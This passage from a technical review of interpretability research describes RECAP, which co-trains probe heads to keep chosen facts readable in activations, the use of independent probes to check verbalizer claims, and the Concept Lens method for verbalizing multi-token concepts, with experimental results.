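Dingeto's own method is called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It adds small linear classifiers, called heads, which read chosen facts from an activation while the target model trains:

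$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal L_\phi\big(h(\theta),y\big)$$

The first term is the model's usual next-token prediction loss, where θ are the model's weights. The second is the heads' error in reading the facts $y$ from the activation $h$, where φ are the heads' weights and $w$ sets how much this error counts. Because the facts come from the text and not from a reconstruction, the model can't lower the second term by discarding them.

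In the synthetic stories, separately trained probes could then read all the chosen details in all five runs, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New verbalizers stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In the story about Mia, the verbalizer now correctly placed her in a forest with a compass. It still invented the object she finds at the end, which the activation could not contain. However, the reconstruction no longer depended on invented details.

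The results were weaker on Pythia-160M. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a readable record of which ones had occurred in the last 64 tokens. A new verbalizer's claims that one of these words had occurred were correct 44 to 46% of the time, compared with 0 to 6% for a model trained without the heads. Its explanations also mentioned 29% of the words that were present, up from 7%, so the gain in accuracy didn't come just from making fewer claims. But the reconstruction still depended on many false words.

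The model's next-token loss rose by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. It lowers the probability the model gives to the right next token by about 1% on average. With 512 words, the loss rose by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by about 13 to 18%. At first, the heads for 512 words kept their own loss low by always predicting that a word was absent, which made nothing more readable. Only a separate probe revealed this failure, and giving more weight to the rare positive cases fixed it.

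### Checking claims with an independent probe

Once a fact is readable, an auditor can check the verbalizer's claims about it with a probe trained separately from the NLA. In the synthetic stories, Dingeto's probes flagged a claim only when they contradicted it with high confidence. On an ordinary model, every flag was correct, but the probes caught just 27 of 733 false claims because their confidence was rarely high. With RECAP, the share of claims the probes could check, among those about the chosen details, rose from 37% to 100%.

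On Pythia-160M, the probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. It still caught false claims in explanations edited to raise their reconstruction score.

These benefits cover only facts chosen in advance. For the next 64 words, which the heads were not trained on, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. The probe was also more accurate than the verbalizer: when both found the same share of the words that were present, about 80% of the probe's answers were right, compared with 44 to 63% of the verbalizer's. An auditor who knows which facts matter might as well use the probe instead of the explanation. The main reason to use an NLA is to learn about things nobody thought to ask about, and RECAP doesn't make claims about those things any easier to check.

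RECAP also changes the model being studied, so it can't help with a finished model that must stay as it is. When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of RECAP's gain disappeared within 250 steps, though using them on every tenth step preserved most of it. Changing the activations that held the chosen content barely affected what the model did, so a readable fact may have no role in the model's behaviour.

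### Proposing concepts and scoring them separately

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a method that leaves the target model unchanged and separates the guess from the check. Their Concept Lens builds on methods that translate an activation into single tokens. Those methods might produce "black" when the activation represents "black hole". Concept Lens finds whole phrases in four steps:

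1. An existing lens ranks the single tokens that best match the activation.
2. The language model reads the original prompt and completes some of these tokens into phrases, such as "black hole".
3. The model reads each phrase in a fixed prompt, which asks it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Its activations during the sentence about Paris, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase.
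4. The method ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the original activation, along with all the single tokens.

The third step turns text back into a vector, much as a reconstructor does, but the model's weights stay frozen and the two halves aren't trained together, so they can't develop a private code. A phrase's score also doesn't depend on the probability the model assigned it in the second step, so a guess doesn't score higher for being fluent.

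Gong and colleagues checked the vectors on 500 words whose correct directions they already knew. They split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", derived a vector from the pieces, and looked for the closest of the 500 directions. The closest direction belonged to the right word 98.0 to 99.8% of the time across five models. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two, found the right word at most 66.8% of the time. Few reconstruction tests have a known right answer to check against.

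In a second check, the researchers swapped the activation but kept the candidate phrases and their vectors fixed. The ranking shifted towards the concept that belonged to the new activation, so it depended on the activation and not only on which phrases suited the prompt. The researchers also replaced one concept's vector with another's in the model. The answer that matched the new concept then appeared among the model's ten most probable tokens in 28 to 61% of trials, compared with 2 to 5% for random vectors.

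Setting up the method for a new model takes little compute. With an existing lens, calibrating all 52 layers the researchers used in Qwen3.6-27B took about 0.1 processor-hours. But the method often fails to propose the expected phrase. On 2,400 prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept, the phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one of the layers tested for 37% or 55% of prompts on average, depending on the lens. The share rose to 80 to 99% when the researchers added the phrase to the candidates. They note that the model may not have represented the expected concept, so some apparent failures could be correct.
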